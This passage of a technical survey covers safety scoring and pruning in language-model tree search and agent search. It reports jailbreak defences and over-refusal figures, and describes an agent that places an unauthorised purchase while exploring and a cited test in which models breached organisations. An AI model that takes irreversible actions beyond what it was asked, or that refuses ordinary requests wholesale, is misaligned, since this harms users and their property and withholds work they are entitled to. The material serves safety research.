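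Other recent papers criticise judging one token at a time, each while proposing its own alternative. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard overfits badly to the meaning of individual tokens, although whether a token is harmful often depends on text much earlier in the answer. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that judging fragments leads to unstable decisions. Its classifier reads complete sentences while the model writes the next ones, and reportedly catches unsafe content substantially earlier than existing classifiers. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming classifiers often block harmless text on sensitive subjects and become less reliable under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. These criticisms are a reason to score search-tree nodes of at least a sentence, even when the program generates text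 in smaller pieces.

A classifier can also read the generator's internal activations instead of its text. *Kelp* (2025) presents a small add-on that does this alongside the model with little overhead. Such a classifier might detect computation that never appears in a node's text. But only developers with access to the model's internals can use it, and Kavumba and colleagues point out that it is tied to the model it was trained on.

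*HaloGuard 2.0* identifies two errors that streaming adds: stopping an answer that would have stayed safe, and stopping only after the user has seen something harmful. Both do less harm in a tree search than in a chat. The search program can hide every branch from the user until the search has finished, so a late alarm wastes computation but exposes nobody to harmful text. A premature alarm loses only one branch, and others may still lead to a good answer. But a tree also makes scoring harder, because sibling branches answer the same prompt and share most of their text. A scorer that mostly judges the prompt will give them all nearly the same score.

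### RAIN

RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference) uses tree search to look for harmless text. It needs no training and no separate safety scorer, because the generator scores its own text. Each node adds a short run of tokens, and the program repeats a variant of the Monte Carlo tree search loop.

1. Selection. Starting from the text it has already settled on, the program uses the PUCT formula to pick a node without children.
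2. Self-evaluation. It shows the model the text up to that node and asks whether the assistant's response is harmful, with "harmless" as option A and "harmful" as option B. Then it swaps the labels and asks again. A verdict of harmless scores +1 and a verdict of harmful scores −1, and the program averages the two. A model that always picks option A gets +1 and −1, so its preference for the letter cancels out to 0.
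3. Averaging. The program backs the score up the path as usual. If three extensions of "Robbing is" score +1, +1 and −1, its value is 0.33. A sibling whose text has a similar meaning gets a smaller share of the same update.
4. Rewinding. The program samples several continuations, attaches them to the node it has just scored, and goes back to the end of the settled text. It keeps all the nodes and their scores.

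When the most-visited first step has a high enough value, or the budget runs out, the program adds that step to the answer and starts a new search from there. RAIN can rewind within a search, but it can't undo a step it has already added.

RAIN's value runs from harmful to harmless, and it differs from V(s) in two other ways. It averages the model's verdicts on partial texts, because the program can score a node without finishing an answer. The average also leans towards harmless continuations, because the selection rule steers the program towards texts that have scored well. This lean is reasonable if the program will keep searching at every step, but the value would understate the risk if the program stopped searching and left the model to write the rest alone.

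Li and colleagues tested RAIN on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of sensitive questions that may draw harmful answers. For LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model without safety training, RAIN raised the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmless from 82.2% to 97.0%. Ten people also rated answers from a different model, LLaMA-2 13B. They judged 89.5% of its answers harmless without RAIN and 96.6% with it. GPT-4's ratings for that model were slightly higher, at 91.1% and 98.3%, but showed almost the same gain.

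The team also compared RAIN with a simpler use of self-evaluation, in which the model writes 500 answers and picks the one it rates best. The last column shows how often the model's verdicts on harm agreed with GPT-4's.

| Model | One answer | Own choice from 500 | RAIN | Accuracy of self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
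| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

With LLaMA 30B, scoring partial texts worked much better than choosing among 500 finished ones, and it took only about four times as long as generating a single answer. The 7B models, whose judgments were barely more accurate than chance, gained about five points.

RAIN also gave some protection against an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. It cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 19% on Vicuna 33B, an open chat model, but only from 86% to 72% on Vicuna 7B. The attack optimised its strings against each model without the search, and Li and colleagues make no claim about attacks designed to defeat RAIN itself. All of these results come from models from 2023 or earlier. They show that searching over partial answers can make a poorly trained model much safer, but newer models with extensive safety training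 have less to gain from it.

### Whether an unsafe child counts against its parent

RAIN lowers a node's score when the text below that node turns harmful. Two later systems differ on this point. Both use Monte Carlo tree search mainly to produce training data, so the scores in the tree determine which reasoning steps the model learns to write.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, pass safety scores back up the tree. Each node is one step of written reasoning about a request. At the end of each rollout, the model rates its own final answer for helpfulness, H, and safety, S, both between −1 and 1. The program combines them as

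R = S · H + 2S

and updates every step on the path with the result. The formula is the same as S × (H + 2), and H + 2 is never below 1, so R is positive for every safe answer and negative for every unsafe one.

| Final answer | S | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe but unhelpful, such as a refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe and vague | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unsafe and detailed | −1 | 1 | −3 |

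Helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer and lowers the score of an unsafe one, because a detailed answer to a harmful request does more damage. Zhang and colleagues take pairs of sibling steps from the finished trees whose average scores clearly differ. They use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model, to train the model to prefer the better step. They then build new trees with the improved model, for three rounds in total.

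The main safety test was StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, which the team disguised with two jailbreak methods. Llama-3.1-8B first scored 0.41, where higher is safer and 1 is the maximum. Training it to imitate step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4o raised the score to 0.65 before any tree search, and the three rounds of tree-based training raised it to 0.88. The model's accuracy on grade-school maths rose slightly, from 85.6% to 87.6%.

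The trees account for only part of this gain. After one round, training on pairs of steps gave 0.70, compared with 0.67 for pairs of whole answers from the same trees. The last two rounds also added jailbreak prompts to the training data.

*PRISM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps each safety score at its own step instead of passing it up the tree. It works with models that read both images and text, and its trees have four levels: analysing the question, describing the image, reasoning about the two together, and answering. GPT-4o scores every step for safety. The program does pass up a separate helpfulness score, which measures how closely a step matches a reference answer.

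Their reason is that harm can enter at any stage, even after correct steps. In one of their examples, a user asks for help restoring missing words in a game and supplies a list of substitutions. The model correctly finds the written question harmless. But when it applies the substitutions to the words in the image, the request turns out to be about harassing someone. If the model then complied, a program that passed the penalty upwards would also penalize its correct reading of the question.

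Li and colleagues tested this choice on Qwen2-VL, comparing PRISM with a version that does pass safety scores back. The first two columns of figures give attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, where lower is safer. The last column gives a usefulness score on ordinary tasks. All versions start from the same imitation training.

| Further training | JailbreakV-mini | MIS | Usefulness |
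|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 30.1% | 38.5 |
| Pairs of steps, no tree | 7.8% | 6.9% | 33.0 |
| Tree, safety passed back | 5.1% | 11.0% | 43.1 |
| Tree, safety kept at its step | 0.38% | 6.0% | 48.9 |

Keeping the safety score at its step gave better results on every measure. This is direct evidence against passing the score back in PRISM's setting, but it doesn't show that STAIR would improve with the same change. Li and colleagues compared PRISM with their own variant, and STAIR directly scores only its final answers, so its reasoning steps would have no scores if it stopped passing those back.

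Chance may explain part of PRISM's result. Suppose two sibling steps each lead to an unsafe answer 25% of the time. With unlimited rollouts, they would have the same average score. With four rollouts each, their counts of unsafe answers will differ 68% of the time, and the training data may then teach the model to prefer one step for no reason. Both teams reduce this problem by discarding pairs whose scores are too close. If the program kept only pairs that differ by at least two unsafe answers, it would keep a pair like this 21% of the time.

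Even with more rollouts, a step that refuses at once can score higher than a correct step that finds nothing wrong so far, because the refusal has no unsafe descendants. A model that learns from such pairs will refuse too early and too often. But if the program passes no scores back from later steps, it can miss a step that looks harmless and still reliably leads to harm, such as "To build a bomb, first you must". PRISM's trees are only four levels deep and end with a scored answer, so a problem hidden in one step soon shows up. In a tree 20 steps deep, the program could do a lot of work before any single step looked bad.

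Both systems also search when they answer a user, where the rules for passing scores back no longer apply directly. Zhang and colleagues use their trees to train a process reward model whose single score covers both helpfulness and safety. Beam search with this model raises the StrongReject score from 0.88 to 0.94. Best-of-N with the same model raises it by about as much, so scoring branches early had no clear advantage over waiting for finished answers.

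In PRISM's answer-time search, the trained model scores its own steps. Beam search with eight times the usual budget produced safe answers to 90% of an especially hard selection from MIS. GPT-4o judged those answers and had also supplied the safety scores for the training data, so any consistent error in its safety judgments could affect both the training data and the 90% figure.

At answer time, an unsafe child should count less against its parent if the program can reliably cut that child. Suppose a node has five equally likely children, one of which leads only to harmful answers and the others only to harmless ones. The node's value is 0.20 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. If the program always cuts the harmful child, the remaining risk is zero and there is no reason to avoid the parent. If it misses that child one time in ten, the risk is 0.02 when the program picks among the remaining children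 at random, and 0.10 when the evaluator always prefers the harmful one.

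## Pruning as penalty, filter and guarantee

Once a safety scorer has scored each node for harm, the search program needs a rule for using the scores. A *penalty* subtracts a weighted harm score from the task score, and the program keeps the nodes with the highest results. A *filter* drops a fixed share of the nodes at each level, starting with the most harmful. A *hard limit* forbids any node whose harm score exceeds a set amount.

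Suppose a program has to choose between two branches. The penalty is 5 points per unit of harm, and the hard limit is 2 units.

| Branch | Task score | Harm | Task score − 5 × harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| B | 20 | 3 | 5 | no |

With the penalty, the program picks B, because its 11 extra points of task score outweigh its 10 extra points of penalty. With the limit, the program picks A, however high B's task score is. Raising the penalty weight from 5 to 6 makes the program pick A over B, but a harmful branch with a task score of 22 would still beat A. For any finite weight, a high enough task score outweighs the penalty, and search programs are built to find high task scores.

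The penalty can also be too cautious. Suppose a branch C has a task score of 6 and a harm of 0.2. Both A and C are well within the limit, but the penalty leaves C with 5 points and A with 4, so the program chooses C over the more helpful A for a reduction in harm that the limit doesn't require.

A filter that drops the worse half of the branches would drop B if the only other branch were A, but keep it if the other branch were worse. Because the filter only compares branches with one another, the developer doesn't have to decide how much harm is too much. The search also always has something left to extend, though what remains may still be harmful.

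Developers can also tune the penalty's weight until average harm meets a target, as *Lagrangian* methods do. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, 2026) reports that such a method improves the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and that it worked best with best-of-N.

### Safe Beam Search

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a filter that uses the generator itself as the safety scorer. During *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, they inserted a special token, the harm tag, into passages that a classifier had marked as unsafe. They placed the tags at random positions, amounting to 5% of each passage's length, and never put them in safe text. The model learned to predict the tag like any other word.

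When the model writes an answer, Safe Beam Search repeats three steps for every token.

1. The program extends each text it holds with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended text, it looks one token ahead and reads off the probability that the model would write the harm tag next. It discards the half of the texts with the highest probabilities.
3. From the rest, it keeps the texts that the model considers most likely overall.

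If four candidates have tag probabilities of 4%, 3%, 0.2% and 0.1%, the program drops the first two. If all four are between 4.6% and 4.9%, it still keeps two of them, even though a model certain it was in the middle of an unsafe passage would give the tag a probability of only about 5%.

The lookahead covers a single token, but the score also reflects text that may come later. The tags sit at random positions in the training passages, so some come before the harmful words, and the model has to learn which openings tend to belong to unsafe passages. The tag's probability is therefore partly a forecast based on those passages.

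A fixed limit on this probability would work badly because an ideal predictor's tag probabilities would fall as the answer grew. Only about 8% of unsafe passages would run for 50 tokens without a tag, so a long stretch without one would be evidence that the text is safe. The drop in probability affects all texts of the same length equally, so it doesn't change their order, which is all the filter uses.

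Maini and colleagues tested the search on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates. The middle column shows the rates when the harm tag is combined with other changes to the training data, such as rewriting harmful web pages to explain their dangers.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining and Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
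| After instruction and safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further training on maths problems | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

In the last row, which is the most informative, a short round of training on harmless maths problems undid most of the standard model's safety training. The search cut the safety-pretrained model's rate from 23.0% to 8.3%, about as large a drop as the changes to the training data had achieved. The search depends on the model having learned the tag early. When the team introduced the tag only in the later instruction training, the rate after the maths problems was about 30%.

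Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether Safe Beam Search damages harmless answers, since it always discards half the candidates. They used ten beams and answers of up to 256 tokens. Under Safe Beam Search, models that had seen the tag from early in pretraining refused ordinary requests somewhat more often than models that first saw it later, but a larger share of the answers they did give were helpful.

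The best time to introduce the tag also depends on the threat. Safe Beam Search worked best against plain harmful requests when the tag was present from the start of pretraining. It held up much better against optimised attack strings of the kind used to test RAIN when the model first spent 20% or 60% of its pretraining on safe text alone. A developer who tuned the filter on plain requests would therefore choose the schedule that is weaker against attack strings.

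### A budget for harm

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the total harm in an answer. The program is called InferenceGuard. A journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, followed in 2026.

They start from a *constrained Markov decision process*, a standard model of making decisions step by step under a restriction. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds one token. A finished answer has a task cost, which is low when the answer is helpful. Every step also has a safety cost, which comes from a trained *cost model* and is high when the text is harmful. The usual problem is to

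minimise E[ Σ γᵗ · task cost at step t ] while keeping E[ Σ γᵗ · safety cost at step t ] ≤ d

where d is the harm allowed and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps slightly less weight.

This restriction applies only to the average over possible answers. If nine answers cost 0 and a tenth costs 50, the average is 5, which satisfies a limit of 10 even though one answer is far over it. Ji and colleagues want every answer to stay within the limit, so they add the remaining budget, z, to the state. It starts at d and changes with each step:

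new z = (old z − safety cost of the step) / γ

Dividing by γ accounts for the lower weight of later steps. With γ = 1, the update is plain subtraction, so starting from 10, steps that cost 2, 0, 3 and 6 leave 8, 8, 5 and −1.

They then leave the task cost unchanged while z is above zero and make it infinite once z reaches zero. No amount of helpfulness can make up for an infinite cost, so the restricted problem becomes an ordinary one in which the program looks for the lowest cost. In practice, the program uses a large finite number n in place of infinity.

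Judging an unfinished answer requires an estimate of how much budget will be left at the end. Ji and colleagues trained a *critic* to provide it, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the generator's internal state and z as input. One of its two output heads predicts whether the finished answer will have budget left, and the other predicts the answer's task cost. They trained the critic on five answers sampled from the generator for each training prompt.

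In the main configuration, InferenceGuard writes up to 128 tokens in four rounds.

1. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the texts it holds.
2. It scores them. In the version that uses both the cost model and the critic, a continuation gets the bad score n if its budget has run out or if the critic puts its chance of finishing within budget at 50% or less. Otherwise, its score reflects its task cost now and the cost the critic expects at the end.
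3. If at least one continuation passes, the program keeps the best quarter and starts the next round.
4. If none passes, the program samples a new batch. This time it bars each token from any position where that token appeared in the failed batch, to force different wording. If the second batch fails too, the program carries on with it anyway.

The 50% threshold in step 2 is lenient. A branch with a 49% predicted chance of going over budget gets no penalty, so the program relies on later rounds to catch it.

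### The theorem and the measured rates

The paper's central theorem is about the version with infinite cost. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next token in every state. If a policy achieves the lowest possible expected cost, and that cost is finite, then it keeps its answers within budget *almost surely* (with probability one), and no other policy that does so has a lower task cost.

A finite expected cost rules out any chance of the policy going over budget, because even one violation in a million answers would contribute a millionth of infinity, which is still infinite. With n = 1,000, the same violation would add only 0.001, and a small gain in helpfulness could outweigh it. In averages like this one, a finite n is therefore a penalty again, though a very steep one. Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-cost problem as n grows.

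The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- Safety costs are never negative, so an answer can't win back budget it has spent.
- The generator's internal state contains everything needed to determine the costs and the next state. The team also makes technical assumptions about boundedness and continuity.
- A policy with finite expected cost exists, so every prompt must have at least one answer within budget.
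- The program actually finds the optimal policy.

No real search meets the last condition. Ji and colleagues measured how close InferenceGuard comes on PKU-SafeRLHF, a standard safety benchmark with 3,400 test prompts. They used Alpaca-7B, an early open model without safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has had such training. An answer counts as safe if its total safety cost is at most 10. Each cell gives the share of safe answers, then the average reward, which measures helpfulness. All the searches use 128 samples.

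| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.47%, 6.15 | 75.89%, 5.83 |
| Beam search with a penalty | 50.19%, 6.58 | 87.35%, 8.63 |
| Beam search with the budget | 58.89%, 8.29 | 97.36%, 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.14%, 7.08 | 99.7%, 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04%, 6.81 | 100%, 10.27 |

The budget beat the penalty on both safety and helpfulness, though the comparison somewhat favours the budget because the safety rate counts exactly what it enforces. In best-of-500 on Alpaca, the answers chosen with the penalty had a better average safety cost than those chosen with the budget (−1.27 against 0.42), but fewer of them were within budget (52.17% against 65.74%). Doubling the penalty's weight raised the share within budget only to 54.01% and made the answers less helpful.

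The largest gain on Alpaca was from 58.89% for plain beam search with the budget to 88.14% for InferenceGuard without its critic. Ji and colleagues describe plain beam search as "blind to its previous mistakes", whereas InferenceGuard samples again and avoids the wording that failed. How the program responded to a failed batch seems to have mattered more here than whether it used a penalty or a limit.

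The theorem describes a perfect search, so the 91.04% doesn't contradict it. If only one continuation in 1,000 stays within budget for some prompt, a batch of 128 will contain no such continuation 88% of the time. After two failed batches, InferenceGuard continues with text that is over budget, and at the end it returns the best answer it has. The cost model has already scored that answer, so the program can detect that it is over budget. Beaver does better because its safety training makes acceptable continuations far more common.

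The 100% for Beaver has a different weakness. The same cost model steers the search and decides which answers count as safe in the evaluation, so a harmful answer that it wrongly scores as harmless passes both times. The theorem has the same gap, because it guarantees a low total cost whether or not the cost tracks harm. Useless text can also pass. With one of the comparison methods, a token-by-token search guided by the cost model, 98.4% of Beaver's answers passed as safe, but their average reward was 0.01 and the samples in the paper are broken, rambling sentences. Even if the cost model were perfect, zero failures on 3,400 prompts would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 0.1%.

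The assumption that costs are never negative, which Ji and colleagues call natural, also looks doubtful because InferenceGuard's own answers have negative average costs: −1.01 on Alpaca and −2.94 on Beaver with the critic. If negative costs add to the budget, a reassuring opening with a cost of −8 raises it from 10 to 18, which allows a later passage with a cost of 17. The total is 9, so the answer counts as safe. A developer could prevent this by treating negative costs as zero.

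A budget for the whole answer is also sensitive to length. A budget of 10 allows a short, dangerous sentence scored at 9 but rejects a long answer made of 21 mildly suspicious passages scored at 0.5 each. A separate limit on each node would catch the dangerous sentence. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, so the results apply to prompts that nobody has optimised to get past the program.

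### How false alarms add up

A hard limit can also remove branches that it should keep. Suppose a program checks every node and wrongly cuts 2% of the safe ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that a safe path of 20 nodes passes every check is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the program loses about a third of these paths.

| Safe nodes wrongly cut | 4 nodes | 20 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
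| 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 2% | 92% | 67% | 13% |
| 5% | 81% | 36% | 0.6% |

To keep 95% of safe 20-node paths, the scorer could wrongly cut only about one safe node in 390. Many published error rates aren't directly comparable to this per-node rate because they cover a whole answer. StreamGuard's false-alarm rate of 4.5%, for example, counts an alarm anywhere in the text. It would be equivalent to about 0.23% per check over 20 independent checks.

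Independence means that a mistake at one node doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. That is unrealistic for a safety scorer, which reads much of the same text at every node on a path. If it wrongly flags a harmless question about poisons at the third node, the word "poison" will still be there at the fourth, and the scorer is likely to flag that node too. In the extreme case, the scorer cuts every node for 2% of harmless questions and makes no mistakes on the others. A given safe path then survives 98% of the time, compared with 67% under independence.

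But correlated errors are worse for the tree as a whole. Suppose a question has five safe paths of 20 nodes that share nothing below the root. With independent errors, the chance of losing all five is 0.33⁵, or about 0.4%. With the extreme correlation, it is 2%, and the failures always occur on the same questions. Someone who asks about medicine or computer security could be refused every time, and more search would not help.

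Some evidence suggests that safety methods of this kind refuse too much. Tan, Dong and colleagues say in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* that earlier defences often reject harmless content, so their method adds up risk over the whole sequence. A running total can let one alarming word pass if the text around it is harmless. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) presents a beam search that mixes a safety-trained model's next-token predictions into those of another model. The search raised the average refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.1% to 91.5%, and kept refusals of harmless requests below 27%. A rate near 27% would be far too high for a general assistant.

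One remedy is to check less often. In *ALIGNBEAM*'s tests on Llama-3.1-8B, intervening in only the first three tokens added 62.3 points to the refusal rate on AdvBench, while continuing past the sixth token added only about four points on AdvBench and a similar test set combined. A program that checked mostly at the start would have fewer chances to cut a safe path. But the requests in these tests are openly harmful, and early checks would miss a branch that becomes harmful only later.

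A second scorer could also review each node before the program cuts it. If it confirms only one in ten of the first scorer's mistakes, the rate of wrongful cuts falls from 2% to 0.2%, and 96% of safe 20-node paths survive. But the program will also miss more harm. If each scorer independently recognises 90% of harmful nodes and both have to agree, the program cuts only 81% of them, and a heavy search tends to find the ones that remain.

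### When no branch survives

A filter always leaves at least one branch to extend, but a hard limit can remove them all. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what the program will return if no branches remain.

When every answer fails, InferenceGuard returns the best of them. This avoids an empty response but gives up the limit on the prompts where it matters most. On Alpaca, about 9% of answers were over budget. If the program had replaced them with a fixed refusal that the cost model accepts, every answer would have been within budget by that model's measure. About 300 of the 3,400 prompts would then have been refused, some of them probably unnecessarily.

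A fixed refusal also gives every prompt at least one answer within budget, which the theorem requires. The simplest way to include it is to add it as an extra child of the root, give it a low task score and exempt it from pruning. The search then returns it only when nothing better survives. Sam and colleagues suggest something similar for Safe Beam Search. Because the model writes the harm tag itself, the search can stop partway, and the service can then replace the unfinished text with a standard refusal.

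The program can go back and try again before it refuses. *CARE*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, pairs a guard model that monitors the text as it is generated with a mechanism for rolling it back. InferenceGuard's results suggest that a second attempt with different wording can produce an acceptable answer to many prompts that would otherwise be refused. The number of attempts needs a cap, because each new batch gives a harmful answer another chance to get past the scorer.

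A tree can end up empty because the request was harmful, the scorer was wrong, or the search stopped too early. Each case needs a different response, but a refusal alone doesn't show which one occurred. A reviewer can tell them apart if the program logs each cut node with its score and the limit that applied. Cut nodes full of detailed instructions for a crime suggest that the limit worked. If the log contains 40 sensible answers about medication doses, each cut at the word "overdose", the scorer needs fixing.

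## Agent searches in which trying a branch acts on the world

An *agent* is a program that lets a language model act through tools, for instance by pressing buttons on a web page or running commands. When an agent searches, some steps in its tree are actions, which limits what pruning can do. A *text node* is a partial answer that exists only inside the search program, so deleting it has no effect outside the program. An *action node* is the state that follows an action, such as the page that appears after a click. To create it, the program has to carry out the action, which may send a message, spend money or delete a file. Pruning the node stops the search from going further down that branch but does not undo the action.

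Suppose a shopper asks a web agent how much delivery costs for a kettle. The agent has access to her shop account, which has a saved card. On the kettle's page, the generator proposes three actions: open "Delivery information", press "Add to basket" and press "Buy now". The program tries each one and scores the resulting page. "Buy now" charges the saved card and leads to a page that reads "Thank you for your order. Delivery: $4.99". The evaluator gives this page the top score because it contains the answer. A safety scorer may flag the purchase as unauthorised and cut the branch, but the shop already has the order, whether the branch is cut by a penalty, a filter or a hard limit.

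In a search over actions, every branch the program tries can do damage, including the ones it abandons, whereas a text search can discard a harmful branch before the user sees it.

The safety check therefore has to come between the proposal and the action. The generator first writes the action as text, such as "click Buy now", which the program can delete before it has any effect. The check has to use the current page and the user's request to predict what the action would do, which is harder than reading the result. Its false alarms are also harder to discover, because the program never loads the page that would have shown the action to be harmless.

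### Searching on a working website

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2025) built a search that tries its branches on working websites. The program keeps a list of the pages it has reached and always continues from the highest-scoring one.

1. It takes the highest-scoring page off the list and has GPT-4o judge it from the user's request and screenshots of the path so far. A completed task scores 1, a path that is on track scores 0.5 and a failure scores 0. The program averages 20 such verdicts.
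2. If the average is high enough, or the program has used up its budget of 20 pages, it stops and goes to the best page it has found.
3. Otherwise it samples 20 proposals for the next action and keeps the five most common.
4. It carries out each of these actions and adds the resulting pages to the list. Each new page starts with the score of the page it came from, and GPT-4o judges it only when the program takes it off the list.

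In the kettle example, step 4 places the order and GPT-4o sees the confirmation page afterwards.

To return to an earlier page, the program resets the whole website and repeats the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose text that the agent has typed into a form. The team could reset the sites because they used WebArena and VisualWebArena, two test suites that run their own copies of sites such as a shop and a forum. An agent can't reset a real shop. If the program simply reloaded the home page and repeated its actions, every return to a page beyond "Add to basket" would add the item to the basket again.

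Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena's 910 tasks, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena's 812. On a subset of 200 tasks, the rate rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with a budget of five pages and 37.0% with 20. The models date from 2024, so the gains are more informative than the rates.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the search is slow, since a budget of 20 can mean up to 20 more model calls in each search. They also write that real-world use will require keeping the search from taking destructive actions, such as placing an order, that irreversibly change the website and are difficult to backtrack from. They suggest using a classifier to predict which actions are destructive and block them, or hand-written rules that put certain pages off limits.

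They also suggest building the safety constraint into the value function. In their design this would come too late to stop "Buy now", because the value function scores each page from a screenshot taken after the program has reached it. It could give the kettle's own page a low score, but then the program would press nothing there, not even "Delivery information".

### Searching in a sandbox

One remedy is to run the actions in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system that the program can reset. This works well for software because code is easy to copy. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to repair faults in code. Each node points to a version of the code saved in Git, a standard tool for tracking changes. The program returns to a node by restoring its version, so code deleted in one branch is still there when the next branch starts. It runs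 tests in containers, which are isolated environments on a computer, and resets the container for each run.

A sandbox also lets the program learn from bad branches. In SWE-Search, a language model scores each step and explains the score, and the generator receives this explanation when it tries again from the parent node. In one case, the agent declared the fault fixed after its tests passed, but the evaluator gave a low score because the tests might have missed something. On the next attempt, the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then found a repair that worked. A check that blocked the first attempt would have prevented the agent from learning from it.

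On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real faults from open-source projects, the average success rate across five models rose from 17.3% without search to 22.3% with it. Antoniades and colleagues report a mean relative gain of 23%, but they divide each gain by the success rate with search. Dividing by the success rate without search gives a gain of about 30%.

Git restores only the files it tracks, and resetting a container restores only what is inside it. Suppose the agent is repairing the kettle shop's checkout code. If the container has the shop's real payment key and an internet connection, a test of the "Buy now" button can charge a real card, and resetting the container won't refund the charge. Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* describes an isolation failure in which misconfigured tests let the models reach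 real organisations. These incidents were not reported as tree searches, but a tree search tries more actions, so a similar failure would have more chances to cause harm.

A sandbox must also resemble the real system, but an outside developer can rarely copy a commercial website along with its inventory, accounts and payment system.

### Searching in a prediction of the page

Where no copy exists, a program can use a language model as a *world model*, asking it what an action would do. WebDreamer, the agent introduced in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), works this way. The generator proposes several actions, and another call removes those that seem irrelevant. For each remaining action, GPT-4o briefly describes how the page would change, and a further call scores the imagined result for progress. The program carries out only the highest-scoring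 action, reads the real page and starts again. The imagined pages are only text in the search tree, so discarding them doesn't affect the website.

The table compares the methods on VisualWebArena's shopping site, all using GPT-4o.

| Method | Tasks completed | Actions per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 19.3% | 4.5 | 88 seconds |
| Search on the working site | 28.9% | 11.4 | 786 seconds |
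| WebDreamer | 26.3% | 4.5 | 179 seconds |

WebDreamer gets most of the benefit of search here without taking more actions than an agent that doesn't search. If each action had an independent 1% chance of doing something irreversible, the risk per task would be about 4% with 4.5 actions and 11% with 11.4. WebDreamer also runs on real websites, where Koh and colleagues' method can't reset the page. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on such sites, it raised the success rate from 26% to 37%.

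WebDreamer's scores measure progress, though, so a correct prediction can still lead to a harmful action. If GPT-4o correctly predicts that "Buy now" will open an order confirmation showing the delivery cost, the program may give that action the top score and press the button. To prevent this, a separate safety scorer would have to evaluate the predicted page before the program acts.

WebDreamer also worked best when it looked only one step ahead. Its success rate fell at two or three steps, mainly because the model generated convenient next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every candidate seemed to lead somewhere useful. But a one-step prediction will miss a hazard two clicks away. *R-WoM* (2025) describes a successor that looks several steps ahead because many actions are irreversible or hard to undo. It supports its predictions with retrieved information.

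Another weakness is that WebDreamer always carries out one of its candidates, even if they all look bad. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*. If no predicted outcome scores above a threshold, their agent, WAC, generates new candidates using the reasons for the low scores. But after a set number of attempts, it carries out the highest-scoring action anyway, when it would be safer to do nothing. WAC completed 24.5% of the tasks on VisualWebArena and 16.0% on Online-Mind2Web. These are gains of 1.8 and 1.3 percentage points over earlier methods, or about four tasks on each suite.

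In some systems the agent itself chooses when to run a simulation. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) examines this arrangement and reports that current agents fail to use the world model to look ahead. A search program can instead simulate every candidate without relying on the agent to ask.

A prediction that sounds right but omits the danger is a harder problem. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026), people assessed 3,000 predictions from ten open models and found 86.1% plausible. In one example, a model correctly predicts that a software update will install, but omits that the update comes from an unverified source. For the kettle, "a page with the delivery cost will appear" would likewise be accurate but incomplete.

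Hu and colleagues also built a benchmark, SafeWebWorld, that requires one of three decisions about an action: execute it, ask the user, or block it. Clicking "Buy now" is a case for asking, because the shopper may well want the item. One model allowed only 0.08% of the unsafe actions, but it did so by blocking almost everything. It blocked 99.9% of the actions it should have blocked and identified none of the cases in which it should have asked. Further training could make models much better at including safety-relevant facts in their predictions while making their decisions about permission worse.

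*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) tests what makes a simulator good enough to reject unsafe actions. In synthetic environments, the safest planner used a model that handled each observed variable separately and learned which variables affect one another. But when the model had to infer the variables, the same structure did worse than no structure. A shop simulator might therefore do better if it explicitly tracked facts such as "order placed" and "card charged" as well as describing the page. The evidence is preliminary, since this version of the paper corrects an earlier one whose main result did not hold.

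### Checking the proposed actions directly

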